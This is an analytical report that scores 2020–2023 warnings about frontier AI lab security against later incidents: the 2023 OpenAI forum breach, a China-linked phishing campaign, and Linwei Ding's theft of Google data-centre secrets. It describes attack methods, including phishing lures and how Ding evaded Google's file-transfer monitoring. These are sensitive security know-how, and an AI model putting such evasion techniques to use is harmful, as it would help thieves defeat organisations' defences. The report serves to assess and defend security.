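# How 2020–2023 warnings about AI lab security compare with later evidence

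## What the warnings of 2020–2023 predicted

In the early 2020s, a few people in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, began to warn that the leading AI companies could not protect their technology from capable thieves, especially foreign governments. These companies, or labs, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable AI models of their time. Much is now known about who attacked these labs and what the attackers got, so it is possible to check the warnings against events. Doing so requires first establishing what the warners wrote, because they hedged more than a short list of their predictions would suggest.

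### What there is to steal

A trained language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model gets good at predicting text. The weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, said in an interview published in June 2022 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that a couple of gigabytes of model data can cost millions to produce. 80,000 Hours wrote in its show notes that training cutting-edge models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the result might then run on an ordinary laptop. Frontier models have since become too large for laptops, but their files are still small relative to what they cost to train. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion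 weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen chip designs. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia, the chip designer. DasSarma doubted that anyone could do much with them, because turning a design into chips takes a factory and very good engineers, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time a rival managed it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said in a 2023 interview that someone who steals weights skips the training run and can then train the model further to undo any restraints the developer put in. 80,000 Hours later excerpted the interview in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, reported in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that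 his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, for a few hundred dollars. The thief still needs chips to run the model. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may never notice the theft.

A lab's algorithmic insights, passwords and customer data are also worth stealing. Algorithmic insights are secret knowledge of how to design and train models. They can leave in code, in documents or in an employee's head, and a competent rival can apply them to its own model. DasSarma also counted the model itself as a hazard, because it might repeat passwords it had seen, and she did not want a new model running code with network access. That last worry is about how a model behaves, and it is not one of the seven predictions.

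An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the lab gave them. A state attacker is a government's hacking or intelligence service, or a group working for one. Most other attackers are criminals after money, though DasSarma thought the difference between them and states could be slight, depending on the country.

### Who gave the warnings

The forerunner of these warnings, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, June 2019), urged people who worry about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to consider working in security. Zabel and Muehlhauser both worked at Open Philanthropy but were not writing on its behalf. Their piece was about careers and covered biosecurity as well as AI.

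In practice, the warnings of 2020–2023 began in May 2022. The EA Forum's *Information security* page lists relevant posts from the effective altruism movement, where much of this discussion took place. For 2020 and 2021, it lists general career advice and a notice about the final report of a US commission on AI and national security, but no post devoted to guarding AI labs.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which Ladish and Lennart Heim published on 2 May of that year, gave the fullest statement of the case. Ladish was then working on security at Anthropic and Heim on AI governance at GovAI, a research centre, but both wrote in their own names. Ladish later recalled that he and Ben Mann, both part-time, were the only members of Anthropic's security team at the time. 80,000 Hours also introduced DasSarma as responsible for security there, so their roles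 must have overlapped. The DasSarma interview, recorded in March, was published in June.

Karnofsky came to the subject through strategy. In *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022), he asked how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI if careful and careless developers were working on it at the same time. He later discussed security on his blog, Cold Takes, in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (February 2023) and *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023).

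These people knew each other, and their warnings were closer to one argument shared by several colleagues than to four independent findings. Two worked at Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed on Cold Takes that his wife worked there and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours told its audience that she was Anthropic's president and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Ladish and Heim thanked Muehlhauser for feedback and drew on his collection of past breaches. Still, the group had inside knowledge of the labs that outsiders lacked, and a lab employee has no obvious self-interest in writing that the industry's security is inadequate, although Ladish also mentioned that Anthropic was hiring.

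The community the warnings came from took them seriously. In April 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours raised information security to its top tier of recommendations, in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). The same year RAND, an American research institute, published an interim report on securing model weights, which began the work that produced its scale of five security levels.

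### How the argument runs

Ladish and Heim began with how much an AI lab has to defend. The 2020 paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and some access to the models, the code usually runs on cloud machines, and every layer underneath contains more software than anyone can check. The Linux kernel alone has over 20 million lines of code. An attacker needs only one way in, such as a browser plugin that secretly copies source code.

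Attackers can also target people. They can trick a developer into giving up a password, take over the phone number that receives login codes, or talk a help desk into resetting an account. DasSarma described a friendly person you meet at a party who becomes a friend, gets you to let them into the building, and plugs a USB stick into a computer. The victim doesn't have to be important, since a guard whose phone is on the office wifi is enough.

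How hard all this is to defend depends on who is attacking. Ladish and Heim thought that keeping out ordinary criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, and that keeping out a state was extremely difficult. Their example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sold to governments and that could take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. DasSarma described one such attack, in which the attackers sent a file in an old image-compression format and used the format's own operations to build a small working computer inside the phone's decompression software. The sure defence would have been not to use phones, but few organisations can do without them.

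Ladish and Heim gave several reasons why a state might spy on AI labs. AI might soon have military uses, for instance in drones or hacking tools. The labs held valuable commercial secrets, in an industry that had raised $216.6 billion. Governments could also read the same arguments about artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), that had persuaded Ladish and Heim, and conclude that they must not let a rival build it first. This last motive depends on what states believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Ladish and Heim recognized that if governments thought AGI too remote to matter, their spies might go after military AI and leave the labs alone.

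The historical support is weaker. Chinese hackers stole designs from American drone companies in 2011–2013, the Manhattan Project leaked, and teenagers probably carried out the 2020 takeover of prominent Twitter accounts and perhaps the Nvidia theft too. But Ladish and Heim picked these cases because they were failures, so the cases can't show how often protection works. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed DasSarma, gave an example of successful protection: the master keys that underpin the internet's naming system sit in a guarded vault that takes six of nine keyholders to open, and as far as anyone knows nobody has stolen them. DasSarma replied that the keys are a very small amount of very valuable information, and that most assets are harder to treat that way. She was right about the difference, since staff rarely need those keys, while the weights of a commercial model have to sit on machines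 that serve customers all day.

Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that security matters because careful developers who hold a lead can use it to make their systems safe. In his view, they lose that advantage if a careless actor can steal the leading system and rush it into use.

### The seven predictions

1. *Lab defences were too weak for capable attackers.* Ladish and Heim called current measures "insufficient". Wiblin suggested to DasSarma that no reliable way existed to stop an advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data, and she answered that this was "kind of right". It is the firmest of the seven, though it is a diagnosis of 2022 more than a forecast, and it concerns top attackers only.

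2. *States would increasingly target labs.* Ladish and Heim thought it "quite likely that state actors will increasingly target organizations developing AGI". That is a real forecast with a stated degree of confidence, conditional on governments coming to see the technology as strategic. "Increasingly" implies a starting level, which they did not give.

3. *People inside, disloyal or deceived, would be a main way in.* "Human operators are generally the weakest part of a computing system," wrote Ladish and Heim. But nearly all their examples are of deceived staff. Disloyalty comes in only by way of their advice to run background checks, and it is DasSarma who named "motivated people within your organization" as a threat of their own. The two halves of this prediction deserve separate scores.

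4. *Suppliers and partners would be attacked too.* Ladish and Heim noted that state attackers commonly go through vendors to reach a valuable target, and might also want the vendors' own secrets. They were fairly firm about this. They added AI governance researchers to the list of likely targets, a detail that a summary easily loses.

5. *Theft would help rivals catch up.* Here the list is stronger than the texts. Ladish and Heim treated a competitive edge as the attackers' motive, and wrote that the stolen Nvidia files "could accelerate competitors' efforts". DasSarma, discussing the same theft a few weeks earlier, thought the files would be of little use without continuing access and a superb engineering team. Nobody predicted how large the benefit would be, and everything depends on a theft taking place.

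6. *Adequate protection would take extraordinary effort and years.* The effort comes from Ladish and Heim, who held that safe paths to AGI "will require extraordinary information security effort". The years come from Karnofsky, who wrote on Cold Takes that secure enough systems for very high-stakes AI "could easily take years" to build. His was a hedged claim about future systems, and he did not say that the labs of 2023 already needed that degree of protection.

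7. *Weights would be stolen if protection did not improve.* No one in this group put it so flatly before 2024. Ladish and Heim spoke of "a large risk" that advanced attackers would hack labs or their suppliers, and Karnofsky on Cold Takes of "a big risk" that someone could steal a powerful system. When Wiblin proposed that we should often expect information this valuable to be stolen, DasSarma called that a good expectation to have and added that it might not be what actually happens. She could not think of any machine-learning model that thieves had taken, a year before the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023. The blunt version is from the talk of February 2024 in which Ladish said that, unless something changed, states would be able to steal weights, and that he expected it had already happened.

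None of the seven predictions has a date. Predictions 1, 3 and 4 were firm, but 3 and 4 apply rules of thumb that hold for almost any large company. Predictions 2 and 6 were hedged, and 5 and 7 were conditional. Prediction 7 is especially hard to refute because, without a date, whoever made it can always say that the theft is still to come.

### Two replies from 2022

The most useful objection to Ladish and Heim's piece came from a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where they also posted it. The commenter agreed that guarding against state hackers is extremely hard but said it didn't matter much, because the share of capability-advancing research that spreads between researchers through espionage is "quite low". This contradicts prediction 5. If the commenter's view held in later years, rivals would catch up mainly by reading papers, hiring people and doing their own experiments,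 rather than through theft.

The objection was reasonable in 2022, when labs still published much of their work. How well it held up would depend on whether they kept publishing, and DasSarma already saw signs of a change in OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 without releasing its code or weights. The objection also doesn't apply to prediction 7, because the objection is about research. The commenter added that misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, should obviously not leak.

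Another commenter, who had worked at two of the biggest technology companies, thought that the warnings did not go far enough. The commenter wrote that a lab would probably need a state's help to keep out another state, and that even the NSA and CIA have failed to keep out moles. To be secure, a lab would have to design, build and run its own hardware, and write its own software with mathematical proofs that it behaves as intended. No single person could have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the largest number of moles the lab could expect. The commenter said that any departure from these practices opens a gap, and that AI developers depart from them everywhere, using software from loosely policed public collections. The commenter had little hope that labs could hold out against hostile states, and feared that careful labs would only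 slow themselves down.

Karnofsky disagreed. On Cold Takes he called protection against theft "very challenging - but possible", and in the 80,000 Hours interview he argued that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can too, with a lot of effort. Wiblin suggested that even a billion-dollar operation would be a trivial expense for China. Karnofsky answered that hard operations often fail, and that a theft is worth much less to the thief if it takes extra months and risks exposure, because the lab may have a better system by then. This seems the sounder way to think about prediction 6, and it means that a single successful theft would not show that defending had been pointless.

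### How to score them

The table sets out, for each prediction, what evidence public by December 2026 would earn which verdict.

| Prediction | Borne out | Partly borne out | Contradicted | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak defences | Breaches or informed assessments show that leading labs could not stop capable attackers | Some labs fell short and others did not | Assessors with access find that leading labs could withstand top state operations | Nobody outside the labs can judge |
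| 2. More state targeting | Several attempts on labs with a credible attribution to states, rising over time | Such attempts, but no measurable rise | Labs with good detection report little state interest | No credible attributions |
| 3. People as a main way in | Disloyal and deceived staff both figure in a large share of known serious breaches | Only one of the two does | Nearly all known breaches came through technical flaws alone | Too few breaches with a known cause |
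| 4. Suppliers attacked | Attackers repeatedly reach lab data or secrets through suppliers or partners | Attacks on suppliers with no clear effect on labs | A long record of lab incidents with no supplier involved | Causes stay secret |
| 5. Theft helps rivals | Evidence ties a rival's marked progress to stolen weights or secrets | Rivals obtained stolen material, with small or unclear benefit | Rivals caught up, and other causes account for it | Nobody can separate the causes |
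| 6. Extraordinary effort, years | Labs that tried hard still lacked protection against top states years later | Protection lagged, but so did the effort | A lab got there quickly at ordinary cost | No outside measure of protection |
| 7. Weights stolen | Confirmed theft of frontier weights from a poorly protected lab | Confirmed theft of lesser weights, or an official allegation without proof | Protection stayed weak, detection was good and no theft occurred | Protection stayed weak, and nobody would necessarily have noticed a theft |

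Court records, government findings and a lab's own admissions count in full. Press reports from unnamed sources count for less, and an expert's hunch that a theft must have happened, such as Ladish's in 2024, does not count at all. A lack of public reports is weak evidence in either direction because, as Ladish pointed out, most names on leaked lists of NSA targets never appear in public breach reports. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not count as theft for predictions 5 and 7 because it doesn't require breaking into the lab. A leak of weights that the developer had already given to outsiders can make a prediction "partly borne out" at most.

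The success of predictions 3 and 4 is weak evidence of the warners' foresight, because anyone could have predicted in 2022 that a fast-growing technology company would have trouble with deceived employees and hacked suppliers. Predictions 5 and 7 were much easier to get wrong, so they are a better test.

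## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages and later attempts by states

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about a break-in, the kind of evidence the warnings had lacked. The public did not learn of it for more than a year.

### The break-in

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco that April and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI.

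This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, which broke the story on 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the text as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to the two people, executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives did not call the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state, and so did not think the breach threatened national security.

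OpenAI has confirmed the incident but little else about it. A spokesperson told the technology site TechRepublic that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The issue could have been a software flaw, a stolen password or a badly set permission. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't use the breach to score prediction 3, that insiders would be a main way in.

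OpenAI admitted the breach, so it counts fully as evidence. The reassuring claim that the hacker got no further than the forum rests on unnamed sources and the company's word. Kevin Townsend, in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), called the breach "relatively insignificant", but he was assuming it was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

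The breach made some employees fear that China could do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best known of those who worried about Chinese espionage, worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets.

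He described what followed in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in June 2024. He first shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the leadership about security, and the leadership was unhappy with him for going to the board. Human resources gave him an official warning, and he recalled the HR person telling him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He acknowledged that he could have been more diplomatic.

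OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that he was one of two researchers dismissed for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also said OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't already been warned over the memo.

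OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with how he described its security. Both sides had interests at stake, as OpenAI was defending its reputation and Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm built on the idea that AGI was near. Outsiders can't tell from these statements why he lost his job. For the seven predictions, the memo matters more than the reason he left, because it shows that at least one employee had told the board that the lab could not keep out foreign spies.

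The dates in these accounts conflict. The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo after the forum breach and had alluded to that breach on the podcast. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into ...*, likewise reports that he joined the superalignment team when it was new, some months after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that funded his previous employer. The major incident Aschenbrenner described came a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an OpenAI employee. If he and Bourgeois both have their dates right, he was talking about a second incident, which OpenAI has not publicly identified.

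Patel's transcript supports this reading a little. According to a correction note, an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident, but the note doesn't identify the right one. Bourgeois, however, spoke as if Aschenbrenner had been describing the forum breach. A second incident is possible, but too uncertain to count for any of the predictions.

Within three weeks of the Times article, five members of the US Senate (2024) cited it in a letter to OpenAI dated 22 July 2024. They asked how the company prevented foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research, and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity.

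### Was national security at stake?

OpenAI's judgment that the breach did not threaten national security is defensible. The hacker seemed to be acting alone and did not take any model weights. Even a theft of weights might have done little harm at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She had a commercial interest in playing down the risk, but Aschenbrenner, who had good reason to play it up, also asked Patel who would care about the theft of GPT-4's weights. OpenAI had fixed the problem and told its whole staff, which suggests it was not trying to hide the breach. A public announcement might also have encouraged other hackers to try.

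This is a good argument that the breach did limited damage, but a much weaker one for keeping the FBI out. "No known ties" describes what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI had decided not to ask the agency best placed to find out more. States sometimes work through criminals, and DasSarma warned in 2022 that in some countries the two are hard to tell apart. Even a hacker acting alone could have sold the material afterwards.

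The intruder's identity is also an unreliable guide to the threat. If a private individual could get into the forum, a foreign intelligence service could have too, perhaps more quietly. The weakness mattered to national security whoever found it first, at least if the forum held anything a state would want.

Aschenbrenner thought labs' secrets were exactly what a state would want. He told Patel that people underrate algorithmic insights compared with computing power, and that in 2024 these insights mattered more than weights. He estimated that better algorithms are worth about half an order of magnitude of computing power a year, or roughly a factor of three, which compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four. A rival two or four years behind on algorithms would therefore need a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large to keep up, unless it could steal them. Labs used to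 publish such ideas, which he thought was why China had some good models, but they had stopped.

Patel was not convinced. He asked why a rival couldn't work out an idea that fits on the back of a napkin, and what there was to copy if the advantage lay in a few researchers' intuition. He also noted that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, as with the light bulb. Aschenbrenner answered with the example of the German atomic bomb project, whose scientists relied on faulty measurements of graphite and turned to heavy water, which was a dead end. Enrico Fermi had better measurements, but his colleagues talked him out of publishing them.

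The graphite story shows that a single fact can save years of work, but it is one case, and Aschenbrenner chose it because it fits his argument. Patel's objection seems right for most ideas, which competent rivals will find on their own after some delay. A forum where researchers discuss unfinished work might still save a rival a lot of time, because it would show what had failed as well as what had worked, and papers rarely report failures. The value of the posts taken in 2023 is unknown. The Times gave no details of them and did not report that anyone had used them, so the breach doesn't support prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up.

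The breach supports prediction 1, that lab defences were too weak for capable attackers. Ladish and Heim were most pessimistic about defending against states, but in early 2023 a leading lab failed to keep out what seems to have been a private individual, which should have been easier. This is evidence about one lab and one kind of secret. It doesn't show that the same hacker could have taken GPT-4's weights, because a company can guard weights much more closely than a staff forum that hundreds of people need to read every day.

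The breach reflects less well on OpenAI's approach to disclosure. The company knew about it by April 2023, but the public found out only because two people talked to a newspaper. A lab whose model weights were stolen might also keep quiet.

### Attempts by states

OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual, so the 2023 breach doesn't count as evidence for prediction 2, that states would increasingly target labs. The best public evidence for that prediction is a failed attack.

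In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign in its *Security Brief*. The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to a single leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) covered the findings, also without naming the target. On 9 October OpenAI disclosed that the attackers had targeted its employees, as Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*.

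The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip" to their emails. Anyone who opened its contents would have seen a document listing plausible error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT installed itself in the background. The program would have let the attackers run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team, contacted the targeted employees and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their work accounts, according to its case study of the group, *SweetSpecter* (2024).

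The attackers had also emailed employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't protect. OpenAI calls those attempts unsuccessful too in its full report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), but doesn't explain what stopped them.

It is uncertain whether SweetSpecter works for the Chinese government. OpenAI called it a "suspected China-based adversary", which refers only to its suspected location. Proofpoint was more cautious. The malware is a customised version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and earlier campaigns contained traces of Chinese, but Proofpoint had no other evidence to strengthen the link. It thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI.

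Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit China's access to such AI. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Proofpoint's own list shows that the malicious files were already circulating that day. The group's other targets are stronger evidence, because they would be much more useful to an intelligence service than to criminals seeking money. They included a South Asian government body and, according to OpenAI, political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

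In July 2026, Chinese hackers targeted AI experts outside the labs in another campaign that Proofpoint found. Despite the headline of *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, the targets Greig (2026) listed were experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. The hackers first sent harmless emails posing as Lynne Edwards Parker, a former White House official, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a foreign policy expert. They invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed. Those who replied got a link that led to a fake login page for Microsoft's file storage service.

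The hackers also impersonated an Anthropic employee, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). This campaign does not count toward prediction 2, because impersonating a lab's employee is not an attack on the lab. It does bear out Ladish and Heim's expectation that AI governance researchers would also be targets.

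The labs seem to expect more of this. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, and that OpenAI reportedly recruited from the CIA. She quoted the chief executive of Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, but Strider sells intelligence on such threats, so he has an interest in customers believing that. The hiring is better evidence because it costs the labs money, but it shows what they fear, not how often anyone attacks them.

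The known attempts are probably not typical of what states can do. The 2024 emails came from a free account and carried malware that Proofpoint did not consider sophisticated. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* covers a report that suspected Chinese hackers have since used an AI-driven tool to break into American agencies, including classified CIA and FBI systems. Hackers that good would be much harder for a lab to notice than the senders of the 2024 emails, so the public record is likely to consist mostly of clumsy attempts. If the report is right, it also weakens Karnofsky's argument that a company can probably be secure because the NSA can.

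This evidence barely supports part of prediction 2. A group that appears to spy for a state tried to break into a leading lab in 2024 and failed. The prediction's word "increasingly" remains unsupported, because a single attempt can't establish a trend.

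## Insider theft: the Linwei Ding case and others

Unlike the OpenAI breach, a theft from Google can test prediction 3, that people inside the labs would be a main way in, because prosecutors laid out in court how the thief did it. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying the company's confidential files on 21 May 2022, nineteen days after Ladish and Heim published their warning.

### What Ding took

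Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, where thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer to train and run AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the machines and the software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded the original charges, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account over almost a year, ending on 2 May 2023.

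Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in these files into seven categories, none of which included model weights. Three covered the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip Google designed, along with the machines built around it and the software that manages it. Two covered Google's systems for graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips it buys from another company. The other two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

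Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they cover different material. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages, which seems to cover only the material that contained trade secrets.

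The chip designs, like the files stolen from Nvidia, would have been hard to use. The software documents were probably more useful, because a company that buys its GPUs could use Google's methods for making thousands of them work together. Ding planned a business that would do this. In November 2023 he sent colleagues at his start-up a document that described their experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

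### Why Google missed it for so long

Google restricted these documents to employees whose work related to them, logged file transfers and monitored data leaving its network. Ding copied text from the original files into another program on his work laptop, saved it in a new format and uploaded the result. According to the indictment, this helped him evade immediate detection. Unlike an outside hacker, he also had Google's permission to read the files.

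Meanwhile, Ding was preparing to leave Google. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

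That November he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026) while he was still a Google employee. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, ran the conference.

Google's monitoring eventually detected that Ding, while in China on 2 December, had uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States because Ding had asked for help making it look as if he were there.

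Google had an automated check for this kind of deception, which compared badge scans with login locations. A scan in America and a login from China should have raised an alarm, but the indictment mentions none. Perhaps Ding did not log in on those days, or hid his location.

After signing the statement, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of his pitch at the conference, cut off his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

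Google's records held evidence of the theft for nineteen months before anyone checked them. Its monitoring system detected an upload in December 2023, but the company seems to have accepted Ding's explanation and did not find the earlier uploads until it heard about his talk. If Ding had not given the talk, he might well have left the country before Google found them.

The Ding case supports prediction 1, that lab defences were too weak for capable attackers, at least where the attacker is an insider. Ding was not especially capable. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in the case, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An employee with training and help from an intelligence service would presumably have done better.

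### Theft and economic espionage

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, as the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to fourteen counts, with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of documents.

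To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a secret, intended that they or someone else other than the owner would benefit, and knew that this would harm the owner. Economic espionage also requires taking a trade secret, but the defendant must intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that serves one. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count of theft, and fifteen years and $5 million for each count of economic espionage.

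Economic espionage is a broader offence than its name suggests, because a thief can commit it without ever having met a foreign official. Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss those counts in 2025 on the grounds that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. He refused, saying that the statute "requires no such government interaction", according to Courthouse News. Chhabria still had doubts about the prosecution. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

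On 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction anywhere on economic espionage charges related to AI, but that conviction stood for less than seven months.

In June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

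The difficulty was mostly timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government dated from later in 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. Around December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai that rewards people for bringing expertise from abroad, and wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

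At a hearing before the acquittal, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from such evidence what Ding had intended in the spring. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find he had conceived the whole plan by May 2022. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, which would have put the theft and the evidence of intent in the same months. But Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was also a theft. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

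The acquittal is therefore weaker evidence about Ding's loyalties than it might seem. It leaves open whether, by December 2023, he hoped to benefit the Chinese government, and the evidence that he did is fairly good. But that evidence consists largely of applications and sales pitches, in which a founder who needs money tells possible funders what they want to hear. His clumsiness also helped him. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) includes the defence-side observations that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can each undermine proof of such intent.

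The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says the espionage convictions failed because prosecutors did not prove that Ding was "working for China". That is a stricter test than the law sets, and the difference matters for prediction 2, that states would increasingly target labs. Even if an appeals court restored the espionage convictions, they would show only what Ding intended or knew, not that China had recruited him or targeted Google. In the public evidence, Ding was the one who approached the state.

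Espionage prosecutions are also hard to complete, so a shortage of convictions is poor evidence that states are uninvolved. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a fifteen-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a company the Chinese state owns or controls.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000. Reports conflict on the size of his fine, though both figures are far below the maximum. Miller reported $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), while Business Today reported $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

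Ding's sentence was light compared with at least one other. According to the Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology from a Californian company, got 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. The technology had direct military uses, which may explain much of the difference. But Ding's punishment would not do much to deter an engineer considering a similar theft from an AI lab, especially if a successful start-up could make him rich.

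Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department was also appealing, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

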